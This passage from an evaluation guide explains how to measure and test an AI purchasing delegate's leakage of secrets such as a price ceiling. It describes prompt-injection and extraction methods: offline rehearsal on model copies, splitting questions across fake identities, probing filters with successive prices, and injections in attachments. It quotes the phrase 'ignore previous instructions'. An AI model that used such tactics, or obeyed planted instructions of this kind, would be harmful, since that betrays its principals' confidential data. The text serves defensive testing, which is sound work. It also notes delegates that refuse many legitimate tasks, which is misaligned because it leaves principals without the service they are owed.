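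An abstraction that is harmless in one setting can be harmful in another. For insurance, Gomaa and colleagues regard a range of asset values as a suitable substitute for an itemised list. But if the machine buyer said its ceiling was "between 50,000 and 60,000", that would be a partial leak, because the seller's agent could rule out 40,000 and 45,000 and refuse any offer below 50,000.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a distinction better suited to negotiations, between necessary information, which is safe to disclose, and exploitable information, which could benefit the other side at the principal's expense. The delegate may use both kinds in its own decisions. By this standard, the machine's required dimensions are necessary and the budget ceiling is exploitable, even though a firm might consider its floor plan more confidential than its budget.

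### Leak rate and leak velocity

The simplest score is the leak rate, which Zhang and Yang define as the share of sessions in which the delegate reveals at least one sensitive item. The score is the same whether the delegate reveals one item or all of them, and whether it does so in its first message or its twentieth.

To capture those differences, Zhang and Yang introduced leak velocity. For a session with $K$ secrets, it is

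$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\log l_i}{(\log l_i)+1}\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\log l_i}$$

Here $l_i$ is the index of the action in which the delegate reveals secret $i$, counting from 1. A secret revealed in the first action scores 1, later leaks score less, and a session without any leak scores 0.

Suppose the machine buyer reveals its deadline in its first action and its ceiling in its fourth. With natural logarithms, the deadline scores 1 and the ceiling scores $1/(1+\ln 4) \approx 0.42$, so the leak velocity is about 0.71. With base-2 logarithms, it would be about 0.67. The paper doesn't state the base, so anyone who reports the measure should state which base they used.

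Leak velocity is useful when searching for attacks because it measures progress that a yes-or-no result doesn't show. If a new attack extracts the deadline two messages sooner, the score rises even though the leak rate stays the same. Leak velocity is less useful to the firm, because it makes a defence that merely delays leaks look better than it is. A ceiling revealed in the twentieth action scores only 0.25, but the seller can still use it to raise the price. In one of Zhang and Yang's first experiments, the average leak velocity was 31.2% while the leak rate was 37.6%. Claims made to the firm should be based on the leak rate.

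Some secrets also matter more than others. Huang and colleagues weight each exploitable fact by severity, from 1 to 3. A model that sees only the conversation tries to reconstruct the facts, and a judge scores each one as 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 according to how much of it was recoverable. The leakage score is the weighted average:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the ceiling has weight 3 and the deadline weight 2, a reply that hints at the ceiling (0.33) and reveals the deadline (1) scores about 0.60. The principal should set the weights, since a firm with plenty of money and an urgent order might care more about the deadline.

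### Usefulness beside leakage

A delegate that says nothing would score perfectly on all of these measures, so testers also need to measure the usefulness of the same version of the delegate.

Zhang and Yang found that a strict defence can make a delegate much less helpful. They replaced the attacker with a counterpart that made harmless small talk and counted how many of the delegate's actions were helpful. The share was 93.4% with basic instructions but 31.2% with their strictest defence. Adding one sentence that told the delegate to deal helpfully with messages unrelated to sensitive information raised it to 96.2%, and leakage under attack did not rise. Small talk is an easier case than a price negotiation, though, where almost every useful message has some bearing on the secret.

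Refusals can also distort the leak rate. Goel and Gurevych correct for this by dividing the leak rate by the share of tasks the agent attempted. One agent in their study refused or deflected 41.9% of its tasks. It leaked in 18.8% of all tasks and 32.4% of those it attempted.

It also helps to report how often the delegate did the job and kept the secret in the same session. In Goel and Gurevych's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro shared everything the task required in 96.6% of 117 scenarios but leaked something in 98.3%, so it did the job without leaking in at most two scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so it did the job without leaking in at least 67.5%. These scenarios involved no attacker, and the researchers had searched for cases in which other models leaked, so the figures are better for comparing agents than for predicting leaks in everyday use.

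Combining usefulness and leakage into one number hides a choice about how to weigh them, which belongs to the principal. Huang and colleagues train their agents with a reward of $U - 0.5L$, where $U$ is task utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and $L$ is leakage. A reply that fully advances the task and reveals every secret scores 0.5, while one that makes modest progress ($U = 0.33$) and reveals nothing scores 0.33. A firm that would lose 9,000 euros if its ceiling got out might well prefer the second reply. In their evaluation, Huang and colleagues report utility and leakage separately.

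A trade-off curve leaves the choice open. The tester runs the delegate at several levels of strictness, measures task success and leakage at each level, and plots the results as points on a graph. For the machine buyer, the points might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Setting | Deals closed with honest sellers, of 200 | Scenarios with a leak under attack, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 192 | 70 |
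| Blocks exact figures | 188 | 31 |
| Declines all questions about limits | 181 | 4 |
| Sends only offers, without explanation | 118 | 3 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 0 |

Only the third setting would support a claim of at least 180 deals and at most four leaks. Sending only offers loses another 63 deals and prevents one more leak, perhaps because the offers still reveal the ceiling. The firm should prefer a rival delegate that closed more deals at every leak rate, but if the two delegates' curves crossed, the better choice would depend on how many leaks the firm could tolerate. A stronger attack could add more leaks at some settings than at others, so the tester should search for new attacks at each setting.

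A measure of usefulness also has to reflect how well the delegate serves its principal. Counting deals isn't enough, because a delegate could close more of them by overpaying. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* tests a defence that adds random noise to a buyer's offers. The noise cut the accuracy of guessers trained only on the original buyer from about 83% to between 33% and 40%. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 97.0% to 90.4%. The buyer also paid more, with the agreed price rising from 0.890 to 0.908 of the buyer's maximum budget, a difference of $54 on a $3,000 budget. The paper calls this ratio "Nash surplus" and reports the increase as a small gain.

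## What may the attacker know, reach and spend?

A leak rate of 2% is hard to interpret unless the tester describes the attacker. A seller's agent that sends the AI buyer one message is a different opponent from one that has read the buyer's instructions and practised on a copy of the buyer for a month. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked verdicts on defences for AI agents. Each verdict holds only for a stated kind of attacker, and a defence that is secure against one kind may leak to another.

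The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a delegate, it helps to divide capabilities into access, which the vendor partly controls, and budget, which is mostly outside the vendor's control.

### Assume that the attacker knows the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning. They want threat models to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, even when the attacker can't see inside the model. A delegate's design could leak, for example, if the vendor advertises its filters, an engineer changes jobs, or a seller's agent coaxes the delegate into repeating its instructions.

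The principle still allows a defence to rely on a small secret, as a cipher relies on its key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Random numbers newly drawn for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

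A hidden list of blocked phrases would fail the second condition for the machine buyer, because a seller's agent can try to elicit various phrases and see which ones never arrive. A password that the firm's staff use to identify themselves could meet both conditions, as long as ordinary software checks it and the language model never sees it.

The secret a defence protects is separate from the secrets it relies on. Tests can blur the two by using a canary, a made-up string planted in an agent's data so that its appearance in the output proves a leak. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), for instance, an attack can succeed by revealing a protected canary. A tester can easily replace a leaked canary, but a patient can't replace a diagnosis, and the firm can't raise its price ceiling just because a seller has learned it. It is also hard to stop a seller from working out the ceiling, because the delegate's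 offers depend on it. No offer depends on a canary, so a delegate could guard one perfectly and still reveal its ceiling through haggling.

### What hiding the design is worth

Nasr and colleagues measured how much one defence, MELON, gained from an attacker's ignorance. MELON protects agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls (requests to other programs). It then runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent repeats one of the earlier tool calls, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the tool results as containing an injection.

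MELON works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. Nasr and colleagues first ran an automated search attack without giving it any information about MELON. It still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, because it happened to generate injections that took effect only in the first run. They then gave the attack MELON's paper and code. It soon generated a more reliable injection, which told any system that was summarising the file to disregard the instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

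Keeping the defence secret made a real difference, since MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and 5% when the attacker did. But even when secret, it failed to stop about three-quarters of attacks. The comparison covers one defence on one model, so testers can't use it to work out how much to add to a leak rate measured with an uninformed attacker.

Another defence, Data Sentinel, had a better secret but was no more effective. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The defender can change the key at will. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case, using text that redefined the task instead of openly overriding it. They did not need the key, so even a secret that meets both of Carlini's conditions does not protect against this kind of attack.

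Nasr and colleagues also want companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system. If a vendor hires people to attack its delegate but withholds the filter's design, the result depends on luck as well as on the filter's strength.

### What the counterpart knows about the principal

Kerckhoffs' principle covers what the attacker knows about the system, but a seller's agent may also know a good deal about the buyer. The buying firm may publish its accounts, trade magazines may list prices for similar machines, and the seller may have dealt with the firm before.

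Such knowledge can turn a harmless reply into a leak. The delegate described earlier says "no" when that is true and otherwise declines to answer. When it declined to say whether it could go above 52 thousand euros, the seller's agent could not tell whether the ceiling was 55 or 60 thousand. A seller that had already narrowed the ceiling to 50 or 55 thousand, using the firm's accounts and its last purchase, could infer from the same refusal that it was 55 thousand.

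A test in which the attacker starts with no knowledge of the firm will miss this. The scenario should therefore list what the counterpart already knows, and the tester should give that information to the attacking agent. The tester also needs to know how well the attacker could guess without any conversation. The original seller, choosing among five possible ceilings, would have guessed correctly 20% of the time and the better-informed seller 50%, and the delegate didn't cause that difference.

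Earlier deals can also reveal how the delegate behaves. A dealer who has watched it close five purchases may notice that its final offers are always just below its ceiling.

### How much of the system the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states and compute gradients. With black-box access and scores, the attacker can send any input and receives scores with the output, such as the probability of each possible next word. With black-box access to text only, the attacker sees only the final reply.

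In a live negotiation, a seller's agent normally sees only text, but the seller may see more while preparing. If the delegate runs on a model that anyone can download, the seller can study it with white-box access. If the delegate's vendor bought its filter from another company, the seller may be able to buy the same filter and read its confidence scores. When Nasr and colleagues fed such scores to their search attack, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three commercial or open detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth.

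A system that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse isn't true. Still, testers shouldn't treat a single white-box attack as the hardest test. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on language models, where the attacker has to choose whole words and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They generally recommend methods that work directly on text, so a tester with white-box access should run those as well.

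The labels also omit a lot of detail. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies that attacked AI agents and released code, prompts or other materials. They classed the attacker as black-box in 13 studies, white-box in five and grey-box, meaning partial access, in three. The remaining study used both black-box and grey-box attackers.

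Two works on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its safety rules, use "black-box" to describe very different attackers. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a black-box attacker controls one user prompt in a single-turn conversation. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, a black-box attacker can observe refusals, revise its prompts repeatedly and practise on other models. Baek and colleagues ask anyone testing a defence to state the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence.

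### Practice before the real session

Offline access is the attacker's ability to practise on a copy of the defended system before the real session. Live access is what the attacker can do during the real session, including how many messages it can send. If a vendor limits the seller's agent to ten live messages, that does not limit how much the agent can practise offline.

The seller can rehearse because many delegates run on the same few commercial models. It opens an account with the model's provider, writes instructions like those of a purchasing delegate, and includes a price ceiling. It then negotiates with this imitation thousands of times. Because the seller chose the ceiling, it can check after each session whether its questions revealed the correct figure. It keeps the ten messages that work best and sends them to the real delegate. At an assumed ten cents a session, 5,000 rehearsals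 would cost 500 euros, and learning the real ceiling could be worth almost 9,000.

The American non-profit MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, describes the parts of this plan. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* warns that applications built on the same model share its weaknesses, so an attacker can look for them through the model's public interface and then target the applications. According to MITRE's *Verify Attack*, an attacker can check that an attack works on one copy of the model, then use it whenever it chooses and on many other copies. The check is hard to detect because it takes few queries or happens entirely offline, so the machine buyer's vendor might see only one polite conversation of ten messages.

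According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, the success of a transferred attack depends on how closely the practice model resembles the target. If the seller's agent practises on an imitation of the machine buyer that lacks the buyer's filter, it could learn questions that the filter then blocks. The seller gets much better practice if it can become a customer of the vendor, because it can then use the delegate itself, with every defence switched on. Otherwise, MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model* suggests training a stand-in on similar data, imitating the target from its replies, or using an existing model. *AISA* (2026), a proposal for a jailbreak defence, assumes that attackers have white-box access to local stand-ins and enough computing power to use them.

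A threat model should specify whether the attacker practised on the bare model, the model with guessed instructions, or the complete delegate with invented secrets.

A threat model should also specify whether the delegate can change between the attacker's practice and the real session. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first. An attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed range of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. When a delegate is on sale to the public, the seller's agent usually moves second. A vendor that revises its filters every week can make old rehearsals less useful, but only until the seller rehearses again.

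### More sessions, more names, more channels

A limit of 40 messages per session allows 400 messages if the seller can open ten sessions. An attack that works only occasionally is more likely to succeed if it can be repeated. The seller's agent can start afresh after every refusal if the delegate forgets each session, but if the delegate remembers, the seller may be able to plant something in one session that takes effect in another. Baek and colleagues found that few of the 22 studies examined attacks that persist across sessions. Memory also gives the attacker more to steal. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* treats data kept from an earlier session as secret, which for the machine buyer would include the ceiling from last year's purchase.

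A ban on second sessions works only if the vendor can recognise the seller. Two agents posing as separate sellers could split the earlier pair of questions, one asking whether the delegate can go above 52 thousand and the other whether it can go above 57. Neither conversation reveals the ceiling, but a dealer who runs both agents learns that it is 55. A tester who gives the attacker only one identity will miss this leak, and so will a judge who reads each conversation separately.

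A seller can also reach the delegate through channels other than the conversation itself. It can attach a data sheet and, in the small print, ask purchasing software to state its maximum budget for warranty purposes. It can put the same request on the product page that the delegate looks up, or in a calendar invitation. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats web pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted, and lets the attacker control at least one of them. Its attacker knows the deployed defence and adapts to it, but can't change the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules.

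Other threat models are narrower. Gomaa and colleagues had their attackers act only through conversation with the user's assistant, so their results don't cover a poisoned data sheet. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* covers untrusted material that an agent reads, but leaves out tools whose replies depend on the agent's query. If an attacker ran a search engine, for example, they would see the query, and any private data in it, before choosing a reply. A counterpart in a negotiation also sees each of the agent's messages before replying, so a defence that did well under that threat model would still need testing in conversation.

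### Counting what the attacker spends

An attack budget can look small or large depending on the unit. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a prompt, typically runs for 500 steps. According to Nasr and colleagues, each step uses 512 queries to the target model, so a run takes 256,000 queries to optimise about 20 tokens, or word fragments. A report that gives only the number of steps makes the attack look about 500 times smaller than it was.

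| Unit | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Queries | How long each one is, and work done on the attacker's own computers |
| Sessions | How many messages each one contains |
| Turns | How many questions or attachments fit into one message |
| Tokens | Differences in price and ability between models |
| Computing time | The speed of the hardware, and ideas taken from earlier attacks |
| Money | Falling prices, and equipment the attacker already owns |
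| Expert hours | Differences in skill between experts |

A tester should report the attacker's budget in several units, because no single unit is enough. For a delegate, the number of live messages matters most to the vendor, which can limit them, while the cost in money gives the firm a rough idea of which sellers could afford the attack.

A report should also state whether the attacker's budget applies to each scenario or to the whole test, because "10,000 practice sessions" could describe either. The claim proposed earlier for the machine buyer allows 10,000 practice sessions in each scenario. Over 200 scenarios, that makes two million sessions, which cost 200,000 euros at ten cents each. A tester might prefer to develop a few attacks on one shared set of 10,000 sessions and reuse them in every scenario, which would cost 1,000 euros.

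Attack success rates against different defences are comparable only when the attackers had the same budget. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* equalises the number of queries for this reason. A delegate that leaks in 5% of scenarios after the attacker has had ten practice sessions may well be worse at keeping secrets than one that leaks in 10% after ten thousand.

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote that no reasonable threat model lets an attacker compute 10 or 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. In a 2019 paper, he and his colleagues changed "no" to "few". An attacker with the equipment and knowledge to run 100 steps can usually run 1,000. Attacks without gradients take longer, and Carlini and colleagues describe using more than 100,000 queries to attack an image classifier as not unusual.

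The argument applies to resources that belong to the attacker. If a seller can run 100 rehearsals, it can probably run 1,000. But a seller allowed 40 live messages may not be able to send 400, because the vendor's software can end the session.

Cryptographers often call a system secure because breaking it would take so much computing. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need around $10^{19}$ years to try them all. A vendor might make the same kind of claim about its delegate on the basis of far less computing. Nasr and colleagues don't regard a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. At an assumed 2 euros per processor-hour, a day on 100 processors costs 4,800 euros. That might deter a seller who hopes to gain 9,000 euros from a single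 deal and isn't sure the attack will work, but a dealer who can use the result on 50 buyers pays 96 euros per buyer.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence worked. They left it to later research to measure how much computing power is needed to break one. That amount is still useful for the firm to know, as long as nobody assumes that an attack is impossible because it needs a lot of computing power.

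### Realistic or worst-case attackers?

Some researchers think such tests give the attacker far too much. Gilmer and colleagues argued that most papers on defending image classifiers studied toy games unconnected to any particular security concern. They asked anyone studying a set of attack rules in a security context to describe at least one convincing situation where the rules apply. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind visible changes, so research on invisible changes to pixels would do little to stop them.

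In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reported that real attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given academic defences low priority. They called for precise threat models that account for the attacker's costs. A seller who wants to know an AI buyer's maximum price will presumably try asking for it before renting 100 processors to run an attack.

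Google recently searched Common Crawl, an archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for prompt injections aimed at AI systems. Most were pranks, helpful guidance, or attempts to keep AI agents away or promote a business. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. Google found no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

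Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of ordinary performance. If the sellers a firm deals with only ever ask for its secrets, and the firm chooses a delegate for its resistance to a month of expert attack, it may end up with one that closes fewer deals.

One argument for testing with worst-case attackers is that a tester uses gradients or 10,000 rehearsals to find out whether a weakness exists, and a real attacker may reach the same weakness another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones, but it doesn't test this. Finding an attack can also be much harder than using it. For example, one injection from Nasr and colleagues' search is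 a short note, which anyone could copy and paste, claiming that company policy requires staff to log calendar changes by deleting a file.

Google's findings are also only partly reassuring. The search began with known phrases such as "ignore … instructions", so it was likely to miss the subtler attacks that Google reported not finding. It covered public web pages but not most social media, and it had no access to private negotiations. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects them to become more numerous and more sophisticated, partly because attackers have begun to automate their work with AI agents, which makes attacks cheaper.

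Much of the disagreement goes away if the tester limits the attacker only where something enforces the limit, as the software does by stopping the attacker at 40 live messages. Nothing stops a seller from renting computers or reading about the filter, so a threat model that rules these out is a forecast of what sellers will bother to do. The firm needs such a forecast to decide how much protection to pay for, but it should make it separately, because sellers' habits can change in a month while the test result stays on file. Gilmer and colleagues' demand for a convincing example still applies, and a large dealer that faces the same commercial delegate every week would satisfy it.

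Testing at several levels lets the firm choose among them. The table lists three attackers for the machine buyer, with illustrative numbers. The strong level details the claim proposed earlier. It allows one live session, so it suits only a vendor that can stop a seller from coming back under another name. Other vendors would have to allow more sessions.

| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
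| Knowledge of the delegate | That the buyer is an AI agent | The underlying model and the vendor's public documents | Everything except the secret, including instructions and filter code |
| Knowledge of the firm | None | Usual prices for such machines | Usual prices, the firm's accounts and its earlier deals with the seller |
| Offline access | None | The same commercial model, with instructions the attacker wrote | A full copy of the delegate, with invented secrets and the filter's scores |
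| Live access | One message, text only | One session of 40 messages, text only | One session of 40 messages, with attachments and a product page the delegate reads |
| Budget for each scenario | One message copied from an old attack | 500 practice sessions, 50 euros and a day of one person's time | 10,000 practice sessions, 5,000 euros of other computing and two weeks of an expert's time |

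## Why must the attack be run against the whole defended system?

Whether a secret gets out depends on how a delegate's language model, filters and data controls work together, so testing them one at a time can make the delegate look either safer or less safe than it is. Separate tests do take less work than an attack on the complete delegate, and each result is easier to interpret.

### One secret's route through a delegate

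The table follows the machine buyer's ceiling of 55,000 euros through a typical delegate.

| Part | Contact with the ceiling | How the seller could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They contain it | The delegate repeats its instructions |
| Model | It uses the ceiling to choose offers | A reply hints at the ceiling, or the offers level off just below it |
| Memory | It keeps the ceiling after the session | The delegate mentions it in a later negotiation |
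| Data access | An email to the bank contains the same figure | The delegate quotes or forwards the email |
| Tools | The delegate types it into forms and searches | The seller gets a copy, or runs the website |
| Input filter | None, as it screens the seller's messages | It admits a message that makes the model reveal the ceiling |
| Output filter | It looks for the figure in outgoing messages | It misses a disguised version |
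| Approval by the principal | An employee sees it in drafts | The employee approves a draft without noticing it |

An attack can enter through one part of the system and cause harm in another. Baek and colleagues describe hostile text that arrives through a tool, distorts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later triggers an unauthorised action.

*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran complete agents through 208 scenarios and examined their tool calls and changed files as well as their replies. OpenClaw running on Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 95.7% of its legitimate tasks but disclosed protected information in 29.3% of trials. Agents that used the same language model inside different software also had different privacy results. Evaluators therefore can't treat a leak rate measured on a bare model as the leak rate of a delegate built on it.

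### How separate tests mislead

Suppose a tester tries the same ten attack messages on two parts of the machine buyer. The input filter, tested alone, lets one message through. The model, tested without the filter, reveals the ceiling in response to one message. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated success rate of 1%, but the actual rate depends on whether the same message succeeded in both tests. If so, the seller's agent can send that message every time and always learn the ceiling. Otherwise, none of the ten works on the complete delegate.

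An adaptive attacker looks for messages that get past the filter and also take control of the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues found such messages, and their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Many of these messages looked like ordinary business text, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many legitimate messages.

Two parts can also create a leak that neither has alone. A model that repeats any number the seller's agent asks for reveals nothing about the ceiling by itself, and an output filter that blocks every message containing "55,000" seems safe by itself. When the two are combined, the seller's agent can ask the delegate to repeat 53,000, then 54,000, then 55,000, and learn the ceiling from which number is blocked.

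Testing one part alone can also overstate the risk, because another part might have stopped the leak. If a tester puts the firm's sick-leave records into a model's instructions and then extracts them, the tester learns what would leak if the firm's data controls failed, but little about a delegate whose model never receives those records.

Some designs rely on such controls instead of expecting the model to recognise an attack. A tester can't attack these controls fairly without understanding how they work.

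### AirGapAgent: releasing only what the task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits an agent in two. Before any contact with the other side, a model called the minimiser reads the user's task and data and selects the data that the task requires. A separate conversational model then talks to the other side and can access only that selection. The other side may deceive the conversational model but can't extract data that model never received. If the task turns out to need more data, the agent can ask the user to release it.

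The researchers tested this on invented user profiles, with one question per conversation. Their attacks used made-up situations that seemed to justify disclosure. In one, the agent was booking a restaurant table when aliens threatened to attack the Earth unless it revealed the user's age. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94.4% of private data from plain questions but only 45.2% from these attacks. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% from plain questions and 96.7% from the attacks. However, it was less useful under attack, sharing 87.3% of the data the task needed, compared with 98.2% for the ordinary agent.

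The 96.7% is weak evidence of protection, because the multiple-choice test counted a fact as protected whenever the minimiser had withheld it, even if the conversational model then guessed it correctly. The attacker's question never reaches the minimiser, so no question could have lowered the score for those facts, and repeating the test would reveal nothing more about them. On a larger set of questions, the score under attack was 93.2% for multiple choice but 84.2% when the agent answered in its own words and only an explicit refusal counted as safe. The stricter score also counted wrong guesses as unsafe, so the true figure may lie in between. Some guesses could be right, because the model can sometimes infer a withheld fact from a released one, such as a user's gender from an email address.

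Changing the minimiser's input is a more informative test. When Bagdasarian and colleagues replaced each task description with its general area, such as "health care", protection against plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

A fair test for the machine buyer would include secrets the purchase requires, such as the ceiling, and secrets it doesn't, such as sick-leave records. The minimiser can withhold the sick-leave records, but it has to release the ceiling if the conversational model is to decide when to walk away. After that, the design gives the ceiling no special protection. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on data that the task plausibly needs, try to infer the rest, or send the firm a convincing request to release more. Testing that last approach requires someone to play the principal realistically, because an approver who always refuses can't leak anything and one who always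 agrees makes the design look worse than it is.

### Firewalls between agents

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing between releasing a fact in full and withholding it is too crude. Their data firewall rewrites the user's records before they reach the assistant, so that a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area". The firewall never receives the other side's messages, so they can't influence it.

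A language firewall uses a language model to convert each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as price and room type. Ordinary software then deletes anything the form doesn't allow and replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3".

The researchers ran 864 attacks from CONVERSE, the benchmark by Gomaa and colleagues. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2% for privacy attacks and from 60.4% to 3.4% for attacks that tried to manipulate the assistant's choices or actions.

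They also compared the firewalls with their own adaptation of AirGapAgent on travel planning. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the adaptation and 5.5% against the firewalls. The comparison was biased in the firewalls' favour because it used the same two user profiles that a language model had used to derive their rules. But overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since only 9.1% of privacy attacks succeeded against the firewalls for two other users.

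Most of the remaining leaks were facts shared in too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. No privacy attack succeeded by defeating the software check, but an attacker who designs an attack for the firewalls may not need to defeat it. Any form for buying a machine must have a price field, and the seller's agent can use that field to repeat the earlier questions about 52,000 and 57,000. Hiding the exact ceiling from the delegate doesn't solve this, because a delegate that knows only "between 50,000 and 60,000" can't tell whether the firm can afford 57,000.

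A fair test would therefore include long runs of valid offers. It would also include false data in valid fields and hostile instructions in the firm's own files, both of which Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude from their threat model.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents untrusted text from changing an agent's plan. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts values for the program to use. CaMeL also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and the software that runs the program can check these labels before each tool call. If a seller's data sheet contains an instruction to email the firm's budget to the seller, the instruction can corrupt a value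 but can't add an email to the plan.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read during office, banking and travel tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. But these were static attacks. CaMeL also relies on the user to approve some actions, and its designers found ways to leak data indirectly, for example by triggering an error.

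*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal argument that, in a program with labels like CaMeL's, changing untrusted data can't change any value labeled as trusted. Planting more instructions to try to add steps to the plan would therefore mostly test the implementation rather than the design, though the implementation is still worth checking.

An adaptive attacker would work within the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) discusses one method, branch steering, in which false data makes the program take a harmful path that the plan already contains. A program that haggles has to accept some prices and reject others, and the seller can learn something about the ceiling from each decision. The labels don't easily prevent this, because an offer calculated from the ceiling inherits the ceiling's restrictions. A strict policy would block the offer, while a looser one would let the seller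 use it to infer something about the ceiling. A fair test of CaMeL as a delegate therefore needs scenarios with real haggling.

Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent pasted a summary of the result into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent followed the instruction and emailed the details to an outsider.

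The researchers fixed this by making agents send data separately from instructions. They then ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. Every success against the individually protected agents exploited the gap between agents. But the tests used no rules about who may read which data, so they don't show how well CaMeL's labels would protect a price ceiling.

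### Removing one part at a time

In an ablation, the tester removes one part of the defence, repeats the attack and checks whether the leak rate rises. Abdelnabi and colleagues did this for travel planning with GPT-5:

| Firewalls switched on | Successful privacy attacks | Successful manipulation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data firewall only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language firewall only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
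| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

Removing either firewall let more privacy attacks succeed, so both helped protect privacy. Removing the data firewall made no clear difference against manipulation attacks, because the gap between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. A tester who had tried only manipulation attacks might have discarded the data firewall as useless.

If removing a part doesn't raise the leak rate, the part may be useless, another part may be blocking the same leaks, or the attack may be too weak to reach it. Removing both parts can show whether one was making up for the loss of the other. The tester should also search for new attacks on each reduced version, since attacks designed for the complete delegate may include unnecessary steps to avoid a filter that is no longer there. If the leak rate falls after a part is removed, the search may be faulty, or the part may have been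 leaking, like the filter that blocked only "55,000".

The matching sanity test is to remove every defence and check that the attack succeeds. Carlini and colleagues recommend leaving in place any components that aren't meant to provide security. If the undefended system still resists, one of those components may be breaking the attack. For the machine buyer, a translation program might be garbling the seller's questions.

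In the experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so its perfect score with CaMeL is no evidence that CaMeL helped. The results for GPT-4.1 are more useful, because 36.1% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.5% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent.

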